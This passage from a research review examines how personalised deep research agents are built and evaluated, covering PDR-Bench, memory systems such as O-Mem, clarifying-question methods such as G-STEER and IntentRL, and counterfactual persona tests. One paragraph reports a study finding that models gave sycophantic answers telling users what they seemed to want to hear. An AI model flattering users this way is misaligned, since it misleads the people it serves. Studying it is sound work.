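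Liang and colleagues also argue that agents struggle to extract preferences from records, because going from context to persona helped more than adding context did. But the goal score they cite, for OAgents, rose more when context was added (from 5.91 to 6.32) than when the agent went from context to persona (from 6.32 to 6.68). For six of the ten systems, adding context also raised the P-score more than going from context to persona did. These agents extracted a good deal of useful information from the records, at least from records that annotators had written to reveal the persona.

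### Scoring a report against somebody else's persona

A better test of tailoring would score each report twice, once against the persona of the user it was for and once against another user's. If the manager's marathon plan scores almost as well for the student, most of its score has nothing to do with him. Liu and colleagues write out such a test for pairs of users. Let F(m, s) be the score of the manager's report against the student's persona, and so on for the other combinations. Then

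Specific fit = [F(m, m) − F(m, s) + F(s, s) − F(s, m)] ÷ 2

In an invented example, the manager's plan scores 6.5 for him and 6.0 for the student, while the student's plan scores 7.0 for her and 6.3 for the manager. The specific fit is (0.5 + 0.7) ÷ 2 = 0.6, so swapping the plans would lower the runners' scores by only 0.6 points on average. If the student's plan is simply better written, its advantage appears in both F(s, s) and F(s, m) and cancels out. The effect of a judge scoring one persona more generously than the other also cancels out.

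Liu and colleagues never built this test. They had a rubric for only one of their two users, so they couldn't score the other's reports and switched to a different method. Nobody else seems to have published the test for research reports. It could be run on PDR-Bench, which has reports for three users on every task and criteria for each user. At the $0.68 per query that Liang and colleagues give for GPT-5, scoring one agent's 150 reports against the other two users' criteria would cost roughly $200 and require no new research runs.

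The closest completed experiment tested chat assistants rather than deep research agents. *UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026) used 1,000 cases from real conversations with a Chinese assistant and described each user by seven coarse facts, such as age group, region and the price range of their device. Several assistants answered with and without this profile. A judge that didn't see the profile preferred the untailored answer in 62.5% of comparisons, which fell to 54.8% when the judge saw the true profile. Replacing the true profile with a scrambled one removed 57% of that drop, so a little over half of the extra credit for tailored answers depended on the profile being the right one. The rest came from showing the judge any profile at all.

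The result also depends on how different the other user is. *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues, 2026) studied a model that sorts news articles into categories with the help of six items from the user's history. The model was 10.1 percentage points more accurate with the user's own history than with a random user's, which is usually about other topics. The advantage shrank to 0.9 points against a history assembled from other people's articles with matching categories and similar content. A model trained to work without any history was only 2.3 points less accurate than the one given the user's own history, so most of the 10.1-point gap came from the harm done by a misleading history.

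*PRIME* (2025) describes a similar experiment in which replacing a user's profile lowered every measure of performance, even when the new profile came from the most similar user available. The experiment also replaced the model weights trained for that user, so the change in profile text may not have caused the drop.

For research reports, this means the student is a rather easy comparison for the manager. They differ in age, money, fitness and family, so if the manager's plan scores badly for her, that may only show that it doesn't suit poor students. A second manager who travels just as much but has no weight or neck problems would make a harder test. PDR-Bench's committee deliberately chose varied users for each task, so its personas mostly provide easy comparisons. Even the harder test would give the manager's plan credit for mentioning the Malamute, because it separates general usefulness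 from fit to one user but doesn't measure whether that fit is useful.

### How a memory system builds a profile

Few users will ever write a persona, so an agent must derive one from their records. A memory system does this by storing what the user says and does and passing the relevant parts to the agent. Liang and colleagues tested three such systems. Mem0 extracts meaningful content from messages and stores each piece separately. Memory OS sorts interactions into short-term, mid-term and long-term stores by age and how often they recur. O-Mem is designed to build an actual profile of the user.

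In *O-Mem* (2025), by OPPO's AI Agent Team, a language model extracts the topic of each new interaction, anything it reveals about the user, and any event in the user's life. The model compares the new facts with those already stored and decides whether to add them, ignore them or update what is stored. A user may mention the same hobby many times, so O-Mem links each trait to the one closest in meaning and has the model condense each linked group. When the user makes a request, O-Mem retrieves traits and events similar to it, past interactions on similar topics, and past interactions that contain the request's rarest word. The rarest word narrows the search because "plan" may occur in hundreds of interactions but "marathon" in only two.

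Condensing information about a user loses detail. In an example from OPPO's team, a user admires a particular lamp and rug in a downtown antique shop, and the system might record only that the user likes vintage decor. That summary would help with a report on furnishing a flat, but not with finding the lamp.

The team also compared O-Mem with plain retrieval from the complete records on LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long conversations. Plain retrieval scored 50.25 using about 2,600 tokens of text per response, while O-Mem scored 51.67 using about 1,500. On this evidence, building a profile reduces the amount of text to read by about 40% but improves the answers only slightly.

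### The test on 50 queries

Liang and colleagues connected three memory systems to Perplexity Deep Research and scored the reports for 50 queries. The P-score was 3.69 with no memory system, 3.55 with Mem0, 3.88 with Memory OS and 4.26 with O-Mem. They compare these scores with 4.58 for the explicit persona and conclude that a significant gap remains.

The size of that gap is uncertain because the persona figure appears to come from a different set of queries. The P-score and all four of its parts match Perplexity's results on the full set of 150 queries to two decimal places. The 50 queries used here were chosen specifically to test memory, so they are unlikely to produce the same five numbers. Perplexity's real score with the persona on these 50 queries could be higher or lower than 4.58.

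It's also unclear what "no memory" means. If Perplexity got the raw records without a memory system, its 3.69 compares with 4.19 on the full set, so these 50 queries are probably harder and the persona might have scored no better on them than O-Mem. If Perplexity got only the task, its 3.69 is close to its 3.58 on the full set, and the natural comparison for O-Mem is a prompt with all the records pasted in, which scored 4.19 on the full set, just below O-Mem's 4.26. Running the same 50 queries once with the raw records and once with the persona would settle this.

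The choice of queries may also favour memory systems. Liang and colleagues chose queries likely to reveal how well a memory system adapts to users, and OPPO's team writes that the benchmark's committee removed some that were too easy or too difficult for the memory system. The team ran everything only once because of the cost, and advises caution with the absolute numbers.

At least seven of PDR-Bench's 14 authors, including first author Yuan Liang, also wrote the *O-Mem* paper. An earlier version of *O-Mem*, submitted to ICLR, presents the Personalized Deep Research Bench as its own new dataset. The published version also reports results on the benchmark, but they are the same scores for goals and content multiplied by ten, so they don't count as a replication.

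The O-Mem paper also compares O-Mem with a version that lacks the list of user traits. Without the list, the average score for goals and content fell from 4.45 to 4.21 on the benchmark's scale, and the retrieved text grew from about 6,500 characters to 28,600. The traits seem to improve fit a little and shorten the retrieved text a great deal, which matches the LoCoMo comparison.

### When memories are out of date

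PDR-Bench's records never contradict the persona, so the benchmark can't show what happens when a user's life changes. Suppose a manager who travels for work takes a desk job and stops travelling. If he never mentions it, O-Mem's update step has no new information to use, and the agent will keep planning hotel workouts.

Several papers from 2026 study this problem, mostly in agents that do shorter tasks than deep research. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) planted outdated records in the memories of agents that use tools. After correction for multiple comparisons, the records clearly harmed only one memory system, a hybrid design. They also did more harm to a system that extracted facts with a language model than to a version that used fixed text patterns, because the model accepted corrupted records that the patterns rejected. That result is suggestive, but it didn't survive the correction.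 O-Mem also uses a language model to extract facts.

An agent can also ignore the right fact after its memory system retrieves it. On the hardest tasks in *When Does Memory Help?*, one memory system retrieved the correct, latest value in 55 cases, and the agent ignored it in 45% of them. Better retrieval barely changed this.

Liu and colleagues saw something similar in their pilot. The mother had said that reading picture books at home hadn't worked. When they asked the model which activity her child hadn't been able to stick with, it answered correctly all ten times. When they asked which activity to leave out of the plan, it chose the picture books only twice. This happened in a long prompt full of irrelevant text, and three of the five decisions they tested didn't get worse as the prompt grew. But the result shows why quizzing an agent about its user is a poor test of whether it will use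 that information.

Evaluating a research report also requires deciding what counts as using an old memory. *PACMI* (2026) has a sensible rule for short answers. An answer fails if it materially relies on an outdated memory or presents it as current, but passes if it mentions the memory only as a contrast or as history. For a manager who no longer travels, a plan could mention the old travel schedule and pass, but it would fail if it were built around hotel gyms. *PACMI* separately checks whether the answer corrects an outdated assumption in the user's question.

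Systems that update memories too readily cause a different problem. *STALE* (2026), a 400-case benchmark that tests whether agents notice when a memory is no longer valid, warns that wrong updates could lead an assistant to overrule preferences the user still holds. For example, the manager may go a month without trips and then travel again.

These errors are hard to trace in an agent that keeps one profile for years. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that a profile can slowly accumulate outdated information and influence later research without any record of when or why it changed. MyScholarQA's cited, editable profiles reduce this risk. O-Mem's condensed traits would need similar links to the original records and their dates before the manager could see that his hotel workouts came from a job he has left.

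## Experiments with agents built to personalise

The agents in PDR-Bench received the persona as extra text in a prompt, and most had no special way of using it. Other researchers have designed systems to personalise research. Li and colleagues bring the user's profile into every stage of the work. Yoon and Lee, like Luo and colleagues, leave the research agent as it is and improve the request before the agent sees it.

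To find out at which stage of an agent a profile helps most, researchers would have to withhold it from one stage at a time. Li and colleagues have the right system for this but don't report such a test. *DRACULA* (2026) prompts a language model to derive ways of tailoring a report from the user's profile and to split them evenly between retrieval, organisation and generation, but this split is a design choice and doesn't show that the three matter equally.

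### An agent that uses the profile throughout

Li and colleagues' agent starts from whatever files the user has, such as drafts, emails and browsing logs. A language model opens each file with a tool for its format and fills in a profile with fixed sections for demographics, learning interests, preferred kinds of response and interaction habits.

The agent then uses the profile to plan, search and write. It researches its sub-questions in parallel, writes new queries after each round for whatever is still missing, and reasons step by step about style before writing the report.

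The user doesn't have to confirm anything along the way. Li and colleagues count this as an advantage over OpenAI's and Google's agents, which rely on the user to clarify the request. But a wrong entry in the profile can then affect every stage before the user sees any of them. MyScholarQA's editable plan helps to prevent this.

### Comparing the results with the users' own documents

To score well on the dataset from Li and colleagues, an agent has to reproduce what the user wrote. The dataset covers 20 researchers with long abstracts, 20 Reddit users with long posts, five Substack authors with reports, and five speakers with talks and essays from TED and Medium.

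The scores below are marks out of 10 from the LLM judge, which reads the agent's text and the original side by side. *Contextual personalisation* measures whether the topics, examples and order suit the user's interests and goals, and *presentation personalisation* measures whether the tone, style and format do. The judge also scores readability and comprehensiveness. Comprehensiveness includes whether the facts are correct and complete.

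| System | Abstracts: contextual | Abstracts: presentation | Abstracts: comprehensive | Reddit: contextual | Reddit: presentation | Reddit: comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 4.81 | 7.78 | 4.55 | 4.37 | 6.89 | 3.88 |
| Model with public search | 5.25 | 7.93 | 4.60 | 4.86 | 7.14 | 3.89 |
| Public search and profile | 5.38 | 8.42 | 5.28 | 5.32 | 6.87 | 4.43 |
| Search of private files only | 6.04 | 8.79 | 4.78 | 5.78 | 7.95 | 4.48 |
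| Li and colleagues' agent | 7.82 | 9.51 | 5.82 | 6.29 | 8.51 | 5.24 |
| OpenAI | 5.40 | 7.55 | 5.30 | 5.58 | 7.82 | 5.10 |
| Gemini | 5.20 | 7.05 | 6.10 | 5.35 | 6.76 | 5.93 |
| Perplexity | 5.15 | 7.30 | 5.10 | 6.04 | 7.20 | 4.87 |
| Grok | 5.00 | 7.10 | 5.40 | 6.18 | 7.65 | 6.26 |

On abstracts, the new agent scored 7.82 for contextual personalisation, far above the best commercial score, OpenAI's 5.40, though Gemini's abstracts were more comprehensive. In the Reddit results, its lead was much smaller. It beat Grok by only 0.11 on contextual personalisation and scored 1.02 lower on comprehensiveness.

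The commercial agents also seem to have lacked the users' private files. Li and colleagues attribute these agents' low scores to their reliance on the web. So the gap on abstracts mostly shows, unsurprisingly, that a researcher's earlier papers help to predict the next one.

The simpler methods in the upper half of the table make a fairer comparison. Adding a profile to the prompt raised contextual personalisation by 0.13 points on abstracts and 0.46 on Reddit posts. A model that searched only the user's files scored 0.79 and 0.92 points higher than the one that searched only public sources. This larger difference fits the earlier concern that condensing a user into a profile loses detail. The full agent gained another 1.78 points on abstracts but only 0.51 on Reddit posts. Without separate tests of its parts, it isn't clear what produced either gain.

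Li and colleagues write that their agent also leads on personalisation for reports and speeches, but the other systems' scores on these tasks are a reason to doubt the measure. On reports, the four commercial agents scored between 4.00 and 4.40 for contextual personalisation, and a model with no search and no information about the user scored 3.78. On speeches, the commercial agents scored between 7.80 and 8.10, and the model with no information about the speaker scored 7.85. That model could not have tailored its speeches to the speaker. It probably scored well because the topic summary in the prompt determines most of a speech's content, so even a generic speech resembles the original.

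The same model, DeepSeek R1, powered the agent and judged the results. If it gives higher scores to its own style, the comparison with the commercial agents is biased in the agent's favour, although the simpler methods probably get the same advantage. Five authors is also a very small sample for a claim about reports.

Li and colleagues gave their agent a fixed copy of Wikipedia from 2018 so that others could reproduce the results, but a copy that old is a poor basis for a market analysis. If the commercial agents searched the live web, they might have found the documents they were supposed to recreate. The experiment is still decent evidence that access to somebody's files helps an agent write like them.

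### Rewriting the request

Yoon and Lee call their rewriting method G-STEER. They train a small model, Qwen3-8B, to search the memories, ask the questions and write the new request.

1. For each of 105 pairs of a task and a user from PDR-Bench, GPT-5.4 reads the request and the benchmark's scoring criteria, and lists the facts about the user that would change the research. There are about nine per pair. It marks a fact as essential if research that ignored it would probably miss a major branch or compare options on the wrong basis.
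2. GPT-5.4 arranges the facts in a graph. An arrow from one fact to another means that the answer about the first affects whether, or how, to ask about the second.
3. A larger model writes example conversations that follow the arrows. They vary in what the memory contains and when the conversation stops. In each one, the assistant checks the memory before it asks the user, and asks about one thing at a time.
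4. The small model learns to imitate these conversations, of which there are about 31,000.
5. The small model then practises on a simulated user. It makes four attempts at each request, and the training makes the choices in the better attempts more likely.

The last step needs a score for each attempt. Leaving out some penalties for repetition and malformed output, it is

Reward = coverage − 0.3 × irrelevance − 0.04 × questions − 0.01 × memory searches

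Coverage is the share of the listed facts that the model has found, weighted by importance, with partial credit for near matches. Irrelevance measures how much it has collected that isn't on the list. With nine equally important facts, one perfect match adds about 0.11 to coverage, so a question with a penalty of 0.04 is worth asking if it has slightly more than a one-in-three chance of finding one. A search of the memory is worth making if the chance is at least about one in eleven.

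In use, the model has neither the list nor the graph. It makes its own list of what it needs to know, fills it in as evidence arrives, and writes a new request from the entries the evidence supports.

In one example, rewriting the request changed the research itself. A user wanted a plan for building a personal media account within six months. Given the original request, OAgents looked up YouTube's and Instagram's advice for creators and American rules on endorsements. The rewritten request specified picture carousels in the style of Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network, and a brand that applied behavioural science to gentle urban wellness without giving medical advice. OAgents then searched for Xiaohongshu's image formats, its rules on health content, and books on habits and nudging.

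### How well rewriting worked

Yoon and Lee tested the method on 45 other pairs, with two research agents. They compared it with methods including CEP, which they adapted from a 2024 method for planning assistants, and Mistral-Interact, a 2024 model that looks for vague instructions and asks about them. They also built a version of IntentRL, Luo and colleagues' method, which asks questions but has no memory to search. The table gives the P-score and quality score of the resulting reports.

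| Request | Questions asked | OpenAI: P | OpenAI: quality | OAgents: P | OAgents: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 3.70 | 5.43 | 5.05 | 6.73 |
| Untrained model with memory and questions | 1.6 | 3.81 | 5.28 | 5.12 | 6.37 |
| Mistral-Interact | 3.6 | 3.28 | 4.71 | 4.94 | 6.05 |
| CEP | 12.0 | 4.25 | 5.40 | 5.53 | 6.37 |
| Adapted IntentRL | 3.4 | 4.22 | 5.69 | 4.93 | 5.92 |
| G-STEER | 4.1 | 4.35 | 5.56 | 5.70 | 6.77 |

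G-STEER raised the P-score by 0.65 points with both agents. It beat CEP by only 0.10 and 0.17, which is too small to mean much with 45 reports. If GPT-5.4's ratings are as noisy as GPT-5's were against the human panel, the average could easily be off by 0.2. A much clearer difference is that CEP asked three times as many questions.

Rewriting the request can also make reports worse. With OAgents, every method except G-STEER lowered report quality, and adapted IntentRL lowered it by 0.81 points. A request full of personal requirements may divert an agent from the subject, or the rewriting model may have garbled the request.

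Yoon and Lee also counted how many of the listed facts appeared in the rewritten requests, weighting each fact by importance. G-STEER covered 43%, CEP 41%, and a model that rewrote the request without asking anything 33%. These figures depend on how similar in meaning two phrases must be to count as a match. The main results use a cut-off of 0.55, on a scale where 1 is identical. An appendix repeats the calculation with five other cut-offs between 0.45 and 0.70, and CEP scores higher than G-STEER at all five. Yoon and Lee acknowledge that the rankings vary and don't claim that G-STEER leads at every cut-off. G-STEER seems to find out about as much as CEP with far fewer questions.

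The order of the questions mattered. Imitating example conversations that followed the graph raised coverage from 38% with no training to 41%, but when Yoon and Lee shuffled the facts in those conversations, imitation brought coverage to only 37%. Adding practice with a simulated user to the ordered version raised coverage by only about one more percentage point. A bigger model did not make up for the lack of training, as the untrained Qwen3-32B covered only 30%.

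### Training a model to ask

IntentRL came out six months before G-STEER and has a simpler task. It can't look anything up, so it learns about the user only from conversation.

Its training data start from 50 detailed requests in DeepResearch Bench, the general benchmark of PhD-level tasks. GPT-4.1 makes each request vague by removing its details, which become hidden wishes for the model to discover. Luo and colleagues add deeper wishes from the benchmark's scoring criteria. These wishes are for content that a good report should contain but that depends on the user's preferred focus, so searching the web wouldn't reveal them.

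Gemini 3 Pro turns the wishes into a graph of multiple-choice questions, in which each answer can lead to further questions. In a published example about how a group of firms is involved in AI, the user first chooses between the firms' outside activities and their internal strategy. Choosing outside activities leads to a choice between investments and products, and choosing strategy leads to a choice between overall direction and staff training. The 50 requests produce 371 routes through all the branches, which a language model writes up as conversations with 2,347 turns in total.

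Training has two stages. In Stage I, the model, Qwen2.5-7B, sees part of a written conversation and proposes the next question. Its reward depends on how close the question is in meaning to one of the wishes that the graph has opened up at that point. The resulting model starts conversations well but drifts off the topic later and keeps asking about things that the user has dismissed. For Stage II, Luo and colleagues let this model talk to a simulated user, add those conversations to the original ones, and train a fresh copy on the mixture. This time there are penalties:

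Reward = 2 × similarity + format, if the question breaks no rule

Reward = format − 2 × penalty, if it does

The format score is 1 for a single question, 0.5 for two at once and 0 for more. A single question with a similarity of 0.8 earns 2.6. The penalty is 2 for the first repeated question and 4 for the second, so these score −3 and −7 if each is asked singly. After nine turns, another model summarises the conversation as a new request for the research agent.

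On the other 50 tasks in DeepResearch Bench, 36% of IntentRL's questions matched a hidden wish, and they uncovered 27% of the wishes. (The paper swaps the definitions of these two figures, but its later analysis makes clear which is which.) The next best method scored 21% and 18%. So about three of IntentRL's nine questions matched a wish, which is good by comparison but might still frustrate a real user. Nine turns worked best in the experiments. Reports improved between three turns and nine, then got slightly worse at twelve.

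### What the questions gained

Luo and colleagues added a clarifying step before four commercial research agents, tried several methods for it, and measured P-scores on 50 pairs from PDR-Bench. The methods included CollabLLM, a model whose training rewards questions for their effect over several turns, and Mistral-Interact, which was introduced in the 2024 paper Tell Me More.

| Research agent | No questions | Agent's own questions | Tell Me More | CollabLLM | IntentRL |
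|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 5.73 | 4.59 | 6.02 | 6.11 | 6.17 |
| Gemini | 6.52 | not tested | 6.84 | 6.83 | 7.06 |
| OpenAI | 5.29 | 5.99 | 6.00 | 6.05 | 6.10 |
| Tavily | 6.62 | not tested | 7.01 | 7.12 | 7.21 |

IntentRL scored highest with every agent, adding between 0.44 and 0.81 points, but other methods achieved most of the same gain. CollabLLM was within 0.1 points of it on three of the four agents, and a separate GPT-4.1 model with OpenAI's recommended prompt did nearly as well when placed in front of OpenAI's agent. Qwen's built-in questions, however, lowered the P-score by more than a point and the quality score by even more, although they had helped on DeepResearch Bench.

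Only 5% of Tell Me More's questions matched a hidden wish on DeepResearch Bench, yet it achieved about 70% of IntentRL's average gain on PDR-Bench. Its questions may have suited the everyday tasks in PDR-Bench better, or a longer and more explicit request may raise the P-score even when it contains little about the user. Luo and colleagues could test the second explanation by having the simulated user answer from somebody else's profile.

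The results also differ between the two papers. Tell Me More helped all four agents in the experiments by Luo and colleagues, but its released model hurt both agents in the tests by Yoon and Lee. IntentRL helped in every case in the first paper, while the adapted version in the second helped OpenAI's agent but left OAgents slightly below its score with the original request. Luo and colleagues used a much larger model to write the final summary, which may be part of the reason. It seems unsafe to assume that a clarifier that works with one agent will work with another.

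Luo and colleagues' results don't obviously support their conclusion that stronger research agents benefit more from clarification. On DeepResearch Bench, OpenAI's agent started with the lowest overall score, 36.62 out of 100, and gained the most, 8.24 points. Tavily's agent started with the highest, 39.42, and gained the least, 2.72 points.

The gains on that benchmark also come partly from the set-up, which removes details from a request and then rewards the model for recovering them. When Luo and colleagues used the original, detailed requests, clarification raised the overall score from 45.21 to 46.76. People who already write careful requests probably have less to gain from answering nine questions. PDR-Bench avoids this problem because its requests kept their original wording.

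### How much a history can replace the user's words

An agent that could work out the answers from a user's history wouldn't need to ask. *APeB* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this with online shopping. Picking a product is a much smaller task than writing a report, but it makes a good test because the user's actual choice is on record.

The benchmark has 5,648 cases from a platform that combines videos with shopping. In each case, a user searched at least twice, looked at ten or more products or videos, and bought something within half an hour. The model receives the products the user looked at, about 14 on average, and has to pick the one they bought. It may also receive records of what the user watched, viewed and bought over the previous 60 days.

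Yang and colleagues tested each case with an early, vague search, such as "campus ootd" (outfit of the day), and with the final, specific one, such as "oversized long-sleeve". GPT-5.2 picked the right product 23.8% of the time from the vague search alone, and 25.6% when it also had 60 records from the user's history. With the specific search, it scored 33.4% without the history and 37.4% with it. The history helped about twice as much with the specific search, but making the search specific raised accuracy far more than adding the history did.

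The history does contain useful information. UniSAR, a conventional recommendation model that Yang and colleagues trained on this kind of data, improved from 14.1% to 25.9% on vague searches when it received the history. The language models scored higher without the history but gained much less from it. Replacing the raw records with a ready-made list of the user's preferences helped two models modestly and GPT-5.2 not at all, so summarising the history is only part of the difficulty. The models also have to apply the preferences to products that differ only in small ways. GPT-5.2 was right 95.9% of the time when the alternatives were random products.

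More elaborate agents didn't solve this. Across eight models, DeerFlow, one of the deep research agents in PDR-Bench, did slightly worse on average on vague searches than the same models did with a single prompt.

Yang and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 rewrite the vague search into a more specific one for the other models to use, based on some of the history. Averaged over the eight models, this raised accuracy from 23.9% to 25.6%, compared with 35.8% when the models used the user's own specific search. Rewriting therefore closed only about a seventh of the gap.

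This comparison is a little unfair to the rewriting model. The shoppers wrote their last search after looking at products. They may not have known at the start that they wanted long sleeves, in which case no history could have fully revealed that preference.

### Asking, inferring and rewriting

G-STEER can use both memory and questions, and its results suggest that most of the improvement comes from the questions. In 22 of the 45 test pairs, the user hadn't appeared in training, so the memory was empty. The P-score still rose by 0.66 points with OpenAI's agent and 0.94 with OAgents, at least as large a gain as across all 45 pairs. The gain for these users must have come from the conversation and the rewriting. This agrees with the shopping results, but 22 pairs is a small sample, and the memories came from the method's own training conversations rather than from years of a user's notes.

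Asking questions even seems to help more than giving the agent the whole persona. In the original tests by Liang and colleagues, the persona raised o3 Deep Research's P-score by 0.33 points, whereas IntentRL's questions raised it by 0.81. The comparison is rough because the pairs differ, but it is still strange that a few answers should help more than the full document. One possible explanation is that rewriting the request turns the relevant facts into instructions. An agent can overlook a budget in the middle of a long persona more easily than an instruction to stay under it.

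The gains from asking questions may also arise because the simulated users are too helpful. In Yoon and Lee's experiments, the simulated user has a list of important facts with a model answer for each, which GPT-5.4 derived from the benchmark's scoring criteria. A good question can therefore reveal part of those criteria. The same is true of IntentRL on DeepResearch Bench. Comparisons between ways of asking are reasonably fair, since the methods in each paper share a simulated user, but the measured gain over the original request is probably too large.

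Both papers' tests of finished reports also omit the obvious simpler method of pasting the persona into the request or having a good model use it to rewrite the request. If that worked as well as a trained clarifier, there would be little reason to question users who already have a good profile. For everyone else, asking still seems better than inferring what they want from their history.

Real users will be worse at answering questions than simulated ones, partly because they get bored and partly because, like the shoppers, they may need to see some options before they know what they want. IntentRL and G-STEER ask all their questions before the research starts, when the user knows least about the subject. An agent that did a little research first could ask the marathon runner whether he would accept a later race, which he may not have realised he needed to consider.

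## Changing one fact about the user and watching what changes

The direct way to see how one fact about the user affects a report is to run the agent on a counterfactual pair, two prompts that differ only in that fact, and compare the results. A P-score applies to one finished marathon plan, so it can't show what the agent would have written for a manager who never travels.

A single pair of reports proves little, because an agent given the same prompt twice will also write two different reports. Chance differences are equally likely in either direction, so they should cancel out over many pairs. If the plans for travellers consistently contain more hotel workouts, the travel is the reason. Auditors of online platforms use the same design. For example, *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) changes a test persona's location, age or gender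 one at a time, and other studies vary the user's political views.

Swapping one fact also shows more than adding a whole persona, because a model may react simply to having a profile. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) took 1,000 queries that had drawn sycophantic answers, which tell users what they seem to want to hear, and repeated them under 20 kinds of personalisation. The sycophancy was a general tendency for 57.8% of the queries and specific to one profile for 5.5%.

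Liu and colleagues brought this design to deep research in September 2026 with a method called DRaligned. They built pairs from PDR-Bench's tasks and personas, and examined the agent's searches and drafts as well as its final report.

### Choosing the fact

For the main study, Claude Opus 5.5 read each task with the persona of a user PDR-Bench matches to it. It went through the persona in order and took the first fact that met seven conditions. Among other things, the fact had to change how a good plan should be written, the request couldn't already settle it, and neither version could reveal the answer. The instructions forbade choosing the fact whose effect would be easiest to see, a sensible guard against rigging the result.

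The model then wrote one sentence with the real fact and another with an invented alternative. It also wrote a short background for both versions, leaving out anything that would make one of them more natural. For a pair that changes a user's city from Hangzhou to Nanjing, it left out his graduate school and a remark about Hangzhou's internet culture.

Two sessions of a smaller Claude model looked for contradictions and similar faults, and a fact was removed only if both sessions found the same fault. No person checked these pairs. The sessions weren't required to judge whether a fact mattered to the task, so the claim that each one does depends on one model's judgement.

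### Labelling searches, drafts and advice

The agent receives the task, the background and one version of the fact in a single message. It can search, read pages, save drafts and submit a report, but it can't ask the user anything. A DeepSeek model, the evaluator, then reads what the agent did. The evaluator sees both versions of the fact but isn't told which one the agent had.

For each search request, the evaluator decides whether the information would be useful under only one version or under both or neither, or marks the request as unclear. If it picks one version, it must quote the words in the request that justify the choice.

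For drafts and final reports, the evaluator lists the advice that bears on the fact and marks which version of the fact each item fits. A program then labels the report, counting only the agent's own main advice. If at least one item of that advice fits Hangzhou and none fits Nanjing, the report leans to Hangzhou. If there are items for each city, it leans to both, and if no item fits either city in particular, the label is "neither". The number of items for each city doesn't affect the label.

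The evaluator reads everything twice, with the two versions in reverse order the second time, and the program accepts a label only if the readings agree. Liu and colleagues took this precaution because of an earlier test, in which they asked a judge to read two whole reports and match them to two users. The judge gave an answer for 76.7% of the pairs in which both reports were for the same user, where there was nothing to find, and for 65.7% of the pairs with different users.

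In another early test, the users differed only in whether they had a cat, which was irrelevant to the task. The evaluator identified the right user 70% of the time, because 4 of the 20 reports for cat owners mentioned the cat. DRaligned would ignore those mentions unless they affected the main advice.

### A pair about car insurance

Call the real version of the fact A and the invented one B. The signed contrast between the two final reports is

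d = [s(A) − s(B)] ÷ 2

Here s(A) and s(B) are the scores of the reports written for users A and B. A report scores 1 if it leans to A, −1 if it leans to B, and 0 if it leans to both or neither. The contrast is 1 if each report leans to its own user, 0 if the two reports score the same, and −1 if each leans to the other user.

In one pair, an engineer wants insurance for his first car, a small SUV, on a budget of about 3,500 to 4,500 yuan a year. He lives in Hangzhou in version A and Nanjing in version B. Gemini 3.8 Flash made three searches in each run, on topics such as theft cover and new-driver discounts. None of the searches named either city. The report for version A priced a policy for a car insured in Hangzhou, and the report for version B priced one for a car bought in Nanjing. The contrast for the final reports is therefore [1 − (−1)] ÷ 2 = 1.

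For searches, s is the number of requests that lean to A minus the number that lean to B, divided by the number of requests with a clear label. Both runs score 0 ÷ 3 = 0, so the contrast for searches is (0 − 0) ÷ 2 = 0.

The full mark for the reports seems generous. Both mention the many luxury cars on the road, one in Hangzhou and the other in cities such as Nanjing. An agent could produce much of this difference by changing the city's name. Location may well affect the price of insurance, but a contrast of 1 doesn't show that either report got the effect right.

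Some pairs score lower. Claude recommended AI events in both Suzhou and Nanjing to a user who lived in Suzhou. That report covered both cities and the other correctly favoured Nanjing, so the contrast was 0.5. In a skincare pair, Gemini wrote a plan with "45-year-old" in its title, but the evaluator judged that its first-choice product suited the 30-year-old version of the user. Both reports favoured the younger user, so the contrast was 0.

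### What changed and what stayed the same

The main study covered 24 tasks with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Its 272 runs produced 110 pairs. The average contrast was 0.15 for search requests (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.24) and 0.83 for final recommendations (0.72 to 0.92). An earlier randomised study of 180 runs also found that changing the fact about the user changed what the agent delivered (p < 0.001). In that study, a program, not an evaluator model, read the result from a fixed field.

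Liu and colleagues warn that the scores for reports and searches use different scales, so a fivefold difference between them doesn't mean that agents tailor their writing five times as much as their searching. A report gets full marks for a single suitable recommendation, whereas the search score is an average over the whole run. In a task about becoming a manager, DeepSeek made 12 requests for a user in Shenzhen. Two named the city, eight were not specific to either version of the user and two were unclear. With the unclear ones left out, the searches scored −2 ÷ 10 = −0.2. If the matching run had searched for Hangzhou just as often, the contrast would have been only 0.2. Under the rule for reports, the same searches would have scored 1.

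A better comparison uses the 47 pairs whose searches had a contrast of exactly 0. In 28 of these pairs, both final reports had an accepted label, and in 27 of those 28 the reports differed in the expected direction. So the final advice can reflect a fact that had no visible effect on the searches.

The 0.83 is probably too high, though, because only 62.7% of pairs had readable final reports. Liu and colleagues calculate that the contrast could be from 0.17, if the reports in every unreadable pair had leaned to the wrong version, to 0.92, if they had all leaned to the right one. The low end is very unlikely, because hardly any readable reports leaned to the wrong version. If the unreadable pairs had all shown no difference, the contrast would be about 0.55.

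That last assumption may be closer to the truth than leaving those pairs out. The evaluator lists only advice that bears on the fact, so it may find nothing to list in a report that ignores the user's city. Such a report then counts as unreadable instead of "neither". Grok, for instance, twice declined a health request and referred the user to a doctor in much the same words, but one refusal counted as "neither" and the other as unreadable.

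An exploratory study of 127 DeepSeek runs looked at the searches in more detail. A model divided each task into broad subproblems, and in 363 of 390 comparisons the agents for both users had visited the same subproblem. This overlap is not very surprising, because anyone buying car insurance, for example, has to find out what the policies cover. But for 41 of 57 subproblems, the amount of searching differed more between users than between repeated runs for the same user.

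Some tasks in the main study gave the agent two facts to use. None of the 266 search requests expressed both, but 25 of the 29 readable final reports did. This is partly because searches are much shorter than reports. According to *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), almost all of such agents' queries have fewer than 10 to 15 terms, which leaves little room for two facts about a user, while a report can run to thousands of words. It is fairer to compare a report with all the searches in its run. In one parenting task, the user had a five-year-old son and a wife who taught at a primary school. Of DeepSeek's 18 requests, one was clearly about activities for a boy of that age and none was clearly about the wife's job, but its advice used both facts.

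Drafts add little to this picture because agents usually wrote them after finishing their research. Of the 86 runs that both searched and saved a draft, 84 saved the first draft after the last search. Rewriting rarely changed which version the report leaned towards. The final report kept the draft's lean in 39 of the 41 readable cases where the draft leaned towards the right version and the final text differed from the draft.

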